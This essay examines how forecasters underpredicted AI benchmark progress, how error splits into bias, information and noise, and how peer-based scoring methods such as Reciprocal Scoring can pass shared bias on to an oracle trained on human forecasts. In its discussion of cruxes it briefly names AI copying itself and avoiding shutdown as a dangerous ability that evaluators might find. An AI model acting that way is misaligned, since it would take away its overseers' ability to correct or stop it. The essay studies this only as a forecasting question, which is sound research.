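The AI Digest forecasts looked only about a year ahead, while some of the largest misses concerned dates several years away, but a short horizon did not guarantee accuracy. Hypermind's crowd missed badly on MATH and MMLU within a year, and the experts in METR's trial were wrong about tools that already existed. Prieto also found no strong evidence that Metaculus forecasts were worse at about two years ahead than at less than one.

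The AI Digest respondents followed AI closely, which probably helped them. But in METR's trial, the machine learning experts did no better than the economists. Knowing the latest models and scores may be more useful for predicting the next score than for predicting how much AI will help people do their jobs.

There is better evidence that forecasts improve once rapid progress has begun. Two groups recruited in the same way answered the same FrontierMath question, one before o3 and one after, and the later group came much closer to the actual result. Metaculus's forecasters also did well on MATH after Minerva. But in both cases the later forecasters were forecasting over a shorter period, with less room left for surprises.

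Forecasters can still underpredict a visible trend if it speeds up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. A forecast that correctly extended the previous year's growth rate would have been too low both times.

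## What the forecasting cases have in common and how much they prove

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions, and the exercises differ in their participants, time horizons and questions. In the table, "too low" means forecasters expected less progress than occurred.

| Exercise | Who forecast | Horizon | Direction | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind 2021, MATH and MMLU | Paid crowd | Under 1 year | Too low | 38 and 10 points |
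| Hypermind 2021, robustness | Paid crowd | Under 1 year | Too high | 4 points |
| Hypermind 2022, MATH and MMLU | Paid crowd | Under 1 year | Too low | 5.5 and 14 points |
| Metaculus tournament | Users of a forecasting site | 6 months to several years | Mixed | Low on benchmarks, high on computing power and papers |
| XPT, four AI results | Superforecasters | 2 to 3 years | Too low | Gave the results 2% to 20% |
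| XPT, four AI results | Experts | 2 to 3 years | Too low | Gave the results 9% to 44% |
| XPT, carbon capture | Both groups | 2 years | Too high | 32 and 60 times |
| Biosecurity study, virology test | Experts and generalists | Over 5 years | Too low | More than 5 years late |
| LEAP, FrontierMath | Experts | 5 years | Too low | Expected 75% by end of 2030; 94% by September 2026 |
| AI Digest, five benchmarks | Mostly newsletter readers | 1 year | Mixed | From 20 points low to 7 points high |
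| AI Digest, revenue | Mostly newsletter readers | 1 year | Too low | Actual figure 1.9 times the forecast |
| METR coding trial | Economists and AI experts | Tools already in use | Too high | Expected 38% to 39% less time; tasks took 19% more |

The forecasts that were too low cluster on questions about how well the best AI system will do on a hard test. Paid crowds, superforecasters, biosecurity specialists and AI experts all underestimated the results. Forecasters expected too much of carbon capture, supercomputers and coding tools, so general disbelief in technological progress can't explain the pattern.

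### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting error into three parts. Bias is a systematic tendency to set probabilities too high or too low. Lack of information means the forecaster has not seen or used evidence that bears on the outcome. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

They illustrate the difference with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who sees neither toss should say 25%. One who sees the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Her forecasts still average 25%, but they vary because the first toss gives her information about the outcome.

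A biased forecaster sees the same toss but believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, so he says 0% or 60% and averages 30%. A noisy forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one. She says 0% or 50% and averages the correct 25%, but which of the two she says is unrelated to the result.

The expected Brier scores are 0.125 for the informed forecaster, 0.13 for the biased one and 0.25 for the noisy one. Always forecasting 25% would give a score of 0.1875, so the noisy forecaster would do better to ignore what she sees.

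To measure the three parts, Satopää and colleagues imagine that an event happens whenever a hidden quantity *Z*\* is above zero. *Z*\* follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and each forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, *Z*. Then

bias = E[*Z*] − E[*Z*\*], information = Cov(*Z*, *Z*\*), noise = Var(*Z*) − Cov(*Z*, *Z*\*).

Information ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (omniscience). The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, because otherwise they would correct for them.

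Satopää and colleagues applied this to yes-or-no questions from the Good Judgment Project that were open for at most 180 days, using forecasts made 30 days before resolution. They recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Such changes happened about 19% of the time.

| | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 |
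| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 |

Untrained individuals expected too much change. Superforecasters showed little bias in either direction, and the 95% interval around their bias estimate of −0.09 includes zero. Their largest advantage was low noise. Across the comparison groups, removing all noise would have cut the Brier score by roughly half. Removing all bias would have cut it by about a quarter, as would supplying all the missing information.

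Superforecasters' low noise makes them attractive as labelers, but it doesn't protect against a bias they share. Combining many people's forecasts doesn't help much with shared bias either. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. They credit prediction markets and more complex methods with also reducing bias.

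Nobody can yet measure these three parts reliably for AI forecasts. Satopää and colleagues say it is arguably impossible to separate bias from noise on a single event. Their comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions, on subjects so varied that forecasts of different events were only weakly correlated. But the XPT has only four resolved AI results, all closely related, so it is a matter of judgment which part of the error each explanation concerns.

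### Why the forecasts were too low

Relying on base rates, or how often something has happened in similar cases, would produce bias. A forecaster who starts from "the world usually changes slowly" will err in the same direction on every fast-moving question. The forecast also depends heavily on which cases count as similar. Past announcements of AI breakthroughs are a reason for doubt, and some XPT superforecasters reasoned this way, but past benchmarks are a reason to expect rapid progress.

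*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a RAND review drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers, reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A forecaster who had started from that base rate would have expected much more progress on MATH. Forecasters probably went wrong by choosing a poor comparison, not by relying on base rates, which are among their most useful tools.

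Adding up the improvements they can think of can also bias forecasters, because they will leave some out. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) checked the list behind his own MATH forecast and found he had forgotten that future models would train on more data. He credited the extra data with about two points of the gain. Most of the improvements on his list also happened, although he had expected only some of them to. His final forecast was still slightly too high, because he had also used the recent trend.

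A forecaster who misses a recent result lacks information. In the XPT's first round, superforecasters had not taken Minerva into account, and they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. By the final round, at least one participant was citing the Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress.

Some of the information the forecasters lacked was not public. One person who had entered both contests skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before its release.

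In the coin game, a forecaster without information is not wrong in any particular direction. But benchmark scores have been rising, so an out-of-date score is nearly always lower than the current one. People who miss the news will therefore all err downward, which looks just like bias. Missing the news is a good explanation for the XPT's first round, but a weaker one for LEAP's FrontierMath forecast, because the institute gives its panelists background information.

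Weak incentives should mainly add noise, since careless people guess too high as well as too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that some AI Digest respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, roughly the highest possible. Taking a median removes most such errors. Samotsvety's MATH forecast was still far off despite better pay.

Forecasters who care more about winning than about their expected score can have an incentive to report biased probabilities. Satopää and colleagues noticed that superforecasters' probabilities of change fell too low about ten days before questions closed, and they suspect this incentive was the reason. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5%. If it doesn't happen, her Brier score improves from 0.0025 to 0.000025. If it does, her score worsens from about 0.90 to 0.99. Her expected score is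 worse by about 0.002, but her actual score improves 95% of the time, which may be enough to finish first. The same habit would lower forecasts of unlikely breakthroughs, although the evidence for it comes only from the last days of short-term questions.

The contest's poor interface probably explains some of the narrow ranges in Hypermind's forecasts. Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise because it makes forecasts too extreme without moving them all in one direction. But an interface that prevents people from entering a long upper tail also lowers their average forecast, which is bias. The interface's cap on the width of forecasts does not, however, explain why Hypermind's median for MATH was so low.

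The questions themselves may cause bias, because most of them are about the best score by any system. That score can't fall, so a forecast of no change will be either correct or too low.

People may also forget how much a record rises with the number of attempts. Suppose ten developers each release a model with an expected score of 60, and the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. The best of the ten will score about 67.7 on average. Someone who knows each model's expected score and predicts a best score of 60 will be nearly eight points too low on average.

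This explanation fits much of the table. Forecasters overestimated the amount of carbon captured and the time AI saves programmers, neither of which is a record. But they also expected too much progress on the robustness benchmark in the Hypermind contest and on SWE-Bench Verified in the AI Digest survey, where they were forecasting record scores.

Benchmark records can also lag behind what AI can do, because a score counts only if someone runs the test and publishes the result. The RE-Bench record for 2025 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten it if anyone had tested them.

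Forecasters seem to have underpredicted AI progress mainly because they chose comparisons that made slow progress look normal, sometimes worked from old scores, and answered questions where either mistake lowers the forecast. Effort and software mattered less.

### How strong is the evidence?

Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. AI won gold, but that does not show that the true probability was high. Events with a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43. If someone correctly gives 2.3% to each of 38 independent events, there is a 59% chance that at least one will happen. Citing only that event would make a good forecaster look bad.

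The four AI results are more informative taken together. If the superforecasters' probabilities were right and the results were independent, the chance of all four would be 9.3% × 7.2% × 20.1% × 2.3%, or about 1 in 32,000. But one unexpectedly fast period of AI progress could have produced all of them. In that case, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least expected result. How plausible bad luck is as an explanation therefore depends on how closely the results are connected.

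The connection matters as much when comparing superforecasters with experts. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one group gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave it.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

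If the four results are independent, their ratios multiply to about 65, so someone who had trusted both groups equally would now favor the experts by 65 to 1. If all four reflect a single surprise, the first provides nearly all the evidence, and the ratio is only between about 2 and 4. If they amount to two independent surprises, it is about 8.

Suppose a developer initially favors the superforecasters, because of their record in geopolitics, over the experts by 10 to 1. A ratio of 65 in the experts' favor would leave her favoring the experts by 6.5 to 1. If the ratio were only 3, she would still favor the superforecasters by about 3.3 to 1.

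The lower figures seem more realistic. Two of the four results concern competition mathematics, and advances in general-purpose language models raised scores on all three benchmarks.

Even the individual ratios may be too large. The benchmark percentages are presumably the chances each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, but a likelihood ratio should compare the probabilities they gave to the actual score. Suppose one group expects a score of 80 and another expects 70, both with normal distributions and a standard deviation of 10. If the score is 85, the first group gave 4.6 times as much probability to a score of at least 85, but only 2.7 times as much to scores very close to 85.

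Later exercises add more evidence than another benchmark from the same period would, because forecasters had time to learn from the earlier misses. LEAP's experts made their FrontierMath forecasts three years after Minerva, and the forecasts were again much too low. Their answers were similar to the superforecasters', so the problem is not confined to superforecasters.

Sarma and colleagues describe a related pattern in forecasts of human-level AI. Estimates from expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier. In one survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047, but changes in wording alone can move such answers by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration.

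There is good evidence that several kinds of forecasters have underpredicted scores on hard AI tests since 2021. The evidence that superforecasters are especially prone to this is weaker, because it comes mostly from one tournament.

### The choice of questions

A different set of questions could have produced a different ranking. Imagine a cautious forecaster who gives every proposed change a 10% chance, and a bold one who gives every change 30%. Their expected Brier scores depend on how often change happens:

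| Share of questions on which change happens | Cautious (10%) | Bold (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0.49 | 0.33 |

Either person can win without knowing anything about the individual questions. The Good Judgment Project questions that Satopää and colleagues studied were close to the middle row. Questions about nuclear attacks belong near the top, and questions about recent AI benchmarks belong near the bottom. Superforecasters and experts could therefore be about equally accurate over all 38 resolved XPT questions and still differ in accuracy on the AI questions.

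AI benchmarks are also an unusual sample of AI progress. Researchers design them around tasks that current systems do badly, which leaves plenty of room for scores to rise. Developers then work on the benchmarks that attract attention. Once scores on a benchmark approach the ceiling, people stop asking about it. A forecasting contest built from popular benchmarks will therefore tend to include each one while its scores are rising fastest.

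The cases were also selected in hindsight, because people write about forecasts that failed in interesting ways. The Metaculus tournament is a useful check, since Prieto analyzed every question that had a clear answer. Forecasts of benchmark scores were too low there as well, so the pattern is not just a result of picking famous failures. But forecasts of computing power were too high, and an oracle's users will ask about many things besides benchmarks.

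### From test scores to catastrophe

If superforecasters were too cautious about AI progress, their estimates of the risk of catastrophe may be too low for the same reason. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that people skeptical of AI risk relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction seem unlikely. That assumption would also lower forecasts of AI benchmark results, where it has often been wrong.

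Forecasters' risk estimates also depend on when they expect AI to advance. Both the XPT's superforecasters and the biosecurity experts raised their estimates when the institute asked them to assume that AI would reach a particular level by a given year. If forecasters expect AI to advance later than it does, their estimates of risk over a fixed period will probably be too low.

Skeptics can reply that a high test score is weak evidence of harm. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench, which is meant to measure skill at AI research, uses clearly defined tasks with quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. A system that can't yet do all of a researcher's job is still further from being able to kill billions of people, which might also require physical abilities, failures of human defenses and a reason to do it. A forecaster who was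 badly wrong about MATH could still be right about all of these.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed up the XPT with an adversarial collaboration, published in 2024, that tested how much the disagreement about AI risk depends on near-term events. Eleven skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI worked together to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned participants, so this group does not represent experts in general.

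For eight weeks in spring 2023, participants read, argued online and met on video calls. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The median skeptic started at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%, but not necessarily because of the skeptics' arguments. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

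The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and gives some reassuring event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to her current 25%, as they should. The event would change her estimate a lot, but she thinks it probably won't happen.

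One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants. Many kinds of progress in AI capabilities, and AI's near-term effects on the economy, were weaker cruxes. So by the participants' own account, a surprising benchmark score should not have moved them much.

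This makes sense, because the skeptics already thought it 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. If they became certain of it and changed nothing else, their risk estimate would rise by only a ninth, from 0.12% to about 0.13%, assuming all the risk came from worlds with such AI.

Earlier progress could matter more if it changed the skeptics' views about what happens next. The median skeptic's date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the median concerned participant's was 2045. The skeptics thus expected centuries to pass between very capable AI and AI that controls events. Faster progress might shorten that interval and move some of the danger into this century. But benchmarks provide little direct evidence about the interval's length, which also depends on how people respond and how much control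 they give up.

The likelihood ratios show roughly how far the XPT's results could move an estimate of extinction risk. The developer who trusted the superforecasters ten times as much as the experts would start at about 0.6%, the weighted average of the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. If the benchmark results favor the experts by 3 to 1, her estimate rises to 1.0%, and if they favor the experts by 65 to 1, it rises to 2.7%.

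Both increases assume that whichever group understands AI progress better is also right about extinction. The XPT found no correlation between general short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk, so she should probably raise her estimate by less than this. A mistake about benchmarks is a reason to raise very low estimates of AI risk somewhat, but not to multiply them by the same factor as the benchmark error.

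The collaboration gave another reason to be cautious about forecasts of catastrophe. For both sides, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a respected colleague's change of mind would signal important new evidence. Learning from peers in this way is sensible, but people who rely on one another's judgment can also share one another's mistakes, so the agreement of 11 skeptics is weaker evidence than 11 independent opinions would be.

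## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts instead of outcomes

The participants in the adversarial collaboration thought they could learn a lot about AI risk from seeing their own peers change their minds. Organizers use a similar idea in several scoring methods for questions that won't resolve for decades. They score each forecaster by how close her forecast is to those of other good forecasters. Developers who train an oracle on human forecasts score it in much the same way, so the conditions under which these methods work for people matter for the oracle too.

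### How Reciprocal Scoring works

In reciprocal scoring, the organizers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that don't communicate with each other. Each person then answers a question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and earns more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) traces such methods to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a beauty contest in which people win by guessing which faces the other entrants will choose.

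Forecasters scored against each other may agree on something other than the truth. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if all three submit the same number. They could all answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone.

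Now suppose Anna always does careful modeling, and the others know that someone in the group does. A lazy answer will no longer match everyone else's, so Bob and Charlie have to do careful modeling too. This also assumes that everyone expects careful modeling to lead to the same number.

Karger and colleagues also consider forecasters who care about being right as well as about the prize. Suppose a forecaster gives weight α to the squared distance between her answer and the truth, and weight π to the squared distance between her answer and everyone else's average. Her best answer is

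(α × her estimate of the truth + π × the average she expects from the others) / (α + π).

If everyone's information is right on average, a forecaster's best guess about the others' forecasts is the same as her best guess about the truth, so she should report her honest estimate, whatever the weights. A larger prize also gives her a reason to collect more information, which makes her estimate more precise.

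But if she expects the others to be wrong, honesty costs her money. Suppose she gives an AI milestone a 40% chance and expects the others to say 10%. She should report 25% if she cares equally about the truth and the prize, and close to 10% if she cares mostly about the prize. Karger and colleagues recognize this problem and address it by using forecasters with strong records, because then nobody has a good reason to expect the others to be biased. They point out that superforecasters were well calibrated on a broad range of questions in IARPA's tournaments.

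### Why AI questions strain the argument

Skilled forecasters' good record in geopolitics is a reason to expect their forecasts about geopolitics to be unbiased. On AI benchmarks, anyone who has followed the results of Hypermind, the XPT and LEAP has reason to expect bias, because skilled people's forecasts were often too low. When a forecaster is scored against such forecasts, the better she understands this bias, the more she gains by reporting a number she thinks is too low.

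Published forecasts make this worse because they give everyone an easy number to agree on. If both teams know that earlier superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, each can expect the other to stay near that figure, even if many members privately think it's outdated.

The assumption that careful work leads everyone to the same number is also doubtful. In the adversarial collaboration, skeptics and concerned participants studied AI risk for weeks, and their forecasts were still far apart at the end. So a forecaster who knows that someone on the other team works hard still can't tell which answer to expect from them.

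A bias that nobody notices does a different kind of harm, because forecasters who share it still score well against one another. Suppose everyone's information about AI progress leads them to forecast probabilities that are 20 percentage points too low. They will report their beliefs honestly, match one another closely and collect their prizes. Larger prizes will get them to do more research, but if their sources share the same error, the research will reduce the noise in their forecasts without reducing the bias.

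Private information is another problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in a language few people know should ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

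But much of the most useful information about AI is inside a few companies. If each team member has a 1% chance of finding it, the whole team will miss it 61% of the time. A contestant who learned GPT-4's MMLU score months before its release would have earned the most under Reciprocal Scoring by forecasting as if the model did not exist.

Forecasters might also be lazy, or coordinate their answers with a friend on the other team. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring discussions and offering prizes for well-argued explanations. These measures seem practical, but they don't address biases that forecasters share.

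### What the two studies found

Karger and colleagues first tested whether people forecast as well when their score depends on other forecasts as when it depends on outcomes. In June 2021, 1,284 members of the public answered ten questions about what would happen by the end of the month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each with five prizes of $100:

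| Group | How people could win | Median error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome scoring | Being closest to what happened | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal Scoring | Being closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Control | Random draw | −0.34 |

Chance could easily explain the difference between the outcome scoring and Reciprocal Scoring groups, and both did significantly better than the control group. The 17 superforecasters on the panel did best, at −0.87. The Reciprocal Scoring group also seems to have tried about as hard as the outcome group, spending a median of 44 minutes on the survey compared with 41.

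On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, Reciprocal Scoring did slightly worse than outcome scoring (−0.51 against −0.61). This difference is hard to interpret because the measure rewards narrow ranges. Someone whose 5th to 95th percentiles for a temperature are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees gets a total squared error of 1,125 if the temperature is 75. Someone who enters 80 for all five gets 125, even though her forecast allows for no uncertainty.

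The experiment shows that people can forecast well by trying to match accurate forecasts. The superforecasters were predicting ordinary quantities less than a month ahead, so their forecasts were accurate enough to stand in for the outcomes. The experiment provides little evidence about questions on which superforecasters are badly wrong.

Only the second study used two teams of proven forecasters. For two weeks in the summer of 2020, about two dozen of them predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They also predicted the death toll under each of 13 policies, such as a federal mask mandate or a $20 billion prize for a vaccine.

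The researchers asked what would happen if the government adopted each policy immediately. If they had asked for expected deaths "if there is a mask mandate", forecasters might have given a higher number because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. A question about AI catastrophe "if governments pass a strict safety law" has the same problem, since a frightening accident could lead to the law. An oracle trained on answers to such questions could wrongly learn that safety laws make catastrophe more likely.

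The two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between their estimates of lives saved in 2020 (1 would mean identical rankings). Their combined estimate was that a mask mandate would save about 30,000 lives that year, and that masks together with a three-week stay-at-home order would save more than 40,000. Later research supported some of their rankings, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but generally found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders than the teams' high ranking suggests.

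However, the forecasters badly underestimated total deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September that year. Both teams had read much of the same research, which could partly explain why they agreed about policies.

Karger and colleagues also asked participants whether they had always reported their true beliefs. Of the 19 who answered, 12 said they had. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, typically about 15% away from what they believed. That distortion is fairly small, but these forecasters had no well-known record of bias on pandemics to allow for.

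### Intersubjective accuracy in the XPT

For its long-run questions, the XPT paid participants to predict what others would say. Karger and colleagues call this "shadowing" in their 2022 proposal for such tournaments. Each question that will take years to resolve comes with a second question, about other people's forecasts, that the organizers can score within days.

Intersubjective accuracy is skill at predicting other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023 that XPT participants who were better at this gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cites this as a reason to prefer the XPT superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk to Samotsvety's higher ones, since people who predict others well may also predict the world well.

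Another possible explanation is that people often assume others think roughly as they do. Suppose the median estimate of some risk is 1%, and everyone guesses a number halfway between that median and their own estimate. Someone who believes 25% will guess 13%, an error of 12 percentage points. Someone who believes 0.1% will guess 0.55%, an error of less than half a point. If the organizers measure errors in percentage points, people with low estimates will look much better at predicting others, whether or not they are right about the risk.

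Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried others were. That finding fits this explanation, but it also fits the view that these believers understood other people's arguments poorly, so we can't tell from it which is correct.

When the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the XPT's resolved questions, it found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy about real outcomes and their beliefs about risk. Developers who chose labelers by intersubjective accuracy in 2023 would have favored people with low risk estimates, a preference that the outcomes two years later didn't support. Those outcomes covered only short-run questions, so they don't show that the preference would have been wrong, but they are a reason not to treat intersubjective accuracy as a substitute for a track record on AI questions.

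### A predicted vote reported as a probability

LEAP also asked its panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid", rather than "moderate" or "slow", as the best description of AI progress when asked in 2030. The average expert predicted 23%. The institute initially misreported this as the average expert giving a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030.

Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem and raised it in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). A blogger who writes as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then worked through the three questions that the institute had mixed up:

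- What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
- What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

In titotal's example, a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. Her answer to the second question should be 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. The third question is about the share of panelists who will choose "rapid", not a probability. If she were certain that 40% of panelists would choose "rapid" and 60% "moderate", she would answer 0% to the second question and 40% to the third.

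Converting a predicted share to a probability requires knowing how reliable a forecaster thinks the panel is. Suppose she expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. If she predicts that 23% will choose "rapid", she gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance, because 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is about 23%. If she expects 95% and 5% instead, the same prediction implies a 20% chance. Developers who trained an oracle using 23% as the probability label could be nearly right or several times too high.

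The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. If the share is 90% when progress is rapid and 20% when it isn't, a respondent who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should predict 36% under squared error, which rewards predicting the average. Under absolute error, which rewards predicting the median, she should predict 20%, because she thinks progress will probably not be rapid.

Recalculation can't fully correct the data, because many respondents may have misread the question. It was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question. Bouchard, commenting on titotal's post, suggested that the choice of scenarios may have encouraged people to expect more progress, since even the "slow" one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher.

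The institute corrected its wording but defended asking forecasters to predict the panel's vote. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the organizers something definite to score. Ezra Karger added that even a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can provide useful information by predicting what his peers will say. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted this.

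Both sides have a point, and titotal suggests asking both kinds of question. A direct question would show what experts believe, and a separate question about the panel would give the institute something to score. For training an oracle, the direct answer is the right label for the probability of rapid progress.

### When a forecast can replace an outcome

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, work out when a forecast can stand in for an outcome in scoring. Let *t* be the true probability of an event, *y* the forecast, and *L* a proxy label, such as the average of other people's forecasts. The label may vary by chance, with mean *m*. If the penalty is the squared difference between forecast and label, the expected penalty is

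E[(*y* − *L*)²] = (*y* − *m*)² + Var(*L*).

The forecaster can't affect the variance of the label, so her best answer is *m*. A score is strictly proper if her only best answer is always the true probability, *t*. The quadratic score is therefore strictly proper exactly when *m* = *t* for every value of *t*.

Individual labels can be badly wrong without changing the best forecast, as long as their errors average out. If the true probability is 70%, and half the labels are 50% and half are 90%, the best forecast is still 70%. Outcomes are an extreme case. Each outcome label is either 0% or 100%, but across many events with a 70% probability, the labels average about 70%.

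The theorem also gives the condition for honest reporting under Reciprocal Scoring, where the proxy is the other team's median. A forecaster who cares only about the prize does best by reporting her true belief if she expects that median to equal her belief on average.

Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that any proxy made from a crowd's forecasts will be slightly biased in practice. They tested one on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, using pairs of forecasters who had answered many of the same questions. With 30 questions, they estimate that proxy scores identified the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome scores, because scores based on so few outcomes depend heavily on luck.

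The proxy was a crowd average that they had pushed away from 50%. If the average forecast is *m*, their formula gives

*m*² / (*m*² + (1 − *m*)²),

which turns 70% into about 84%. This can help when forecasters have different pieces of evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely, and two people each see one private toss. If both see heads, each should say 68% for the next toss, but someone who knew about both tosses would say 76%.

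If forecasters instead share a bias, the same formula makes the bias worse. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the eventual MATH score, and the formula lowers that to 1.0%.

Proxy scores can also help choose which forecasters to rely on. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) scored forecasters only by comparing them with one another, then averaged the forecasts of the top scorers. Across 14 collections of human forecasts, this was more accurate and more consistent than standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts. It worked about equally well with any of five scoring methods.

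That is good evidence that forecasters who agree with their peers are often more accurate, but the relationship depends on the crowd being roughly right. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. If their forecast were the proxy, someone who said 2% would get a nearly perfect score, and someone who said 60% would get a penalty of 0.33. AI did win gold, so scoring against the outcome gives the first person a penalty of 0.96 and the second 0.16. Developers who selected labelers by agreement with the crowd would have removed the more accurate forecaster.

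### How an oracle inherits the bias

The same algebra applies to an oracle in training. Suppose the true probability of some kind of event is *t* and the forecasts used as labels average *t* + *b*, where *b* is the proxy-label bias. If developers train the oracle to minimize squared error, its expected loss for an answer *y* is

(*y* − (*t* + *b*))² + Var(*L*).

This is lowest at *y* = *t* + *b*, so a well-trained oracle learns the biased number. When the outcome arrives, its expected Brier score is

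(*t* + *b* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*) = *b*² + *t*(1 − *t*).

The last term is the event's unavoidable randomness, and *b*² is the error added by the bias. If the true probability is 50% and the labels average 20%, the oracle learns to forecast 20% and has an expected Brier score of 0.34 instead of 0.25. With more labels, the oracle's forecast approaches *t* + *b*, and its excess error approaches *b*² rather than zero.

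On the Olympiad question, an oracle that is trained on the superforecasters' 2.3% and answers 2.3% has a training loss of zero. When AI systems then win gold, its Brier score is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955, close to the worst possible score of 1. Some of this could be bad luck. If the true probability in 2022 was 30%, the bias was −0.277, which added 0.277², or about 0.077, to the expected Brier score.

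Developers could easily miss such a bias in an oracle that learns from both outcomes and forecasts. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of question, and the oracle has plenty of training examples of each. For 900 of them the labels are outcomes. The other 100 are about AI and have not resolved, so the labels are human forecasts that average 0.3 too low. (The true probabilities must therefore be at least 0.3.) If the oracle learns its labels perfectly, the results are:

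| Questions | Bias learned | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 900 with outcome labels | 0 | 0 |
| 100 on AI with forecast labels | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| All 1,000 | −0.03 on average | 0.009 |

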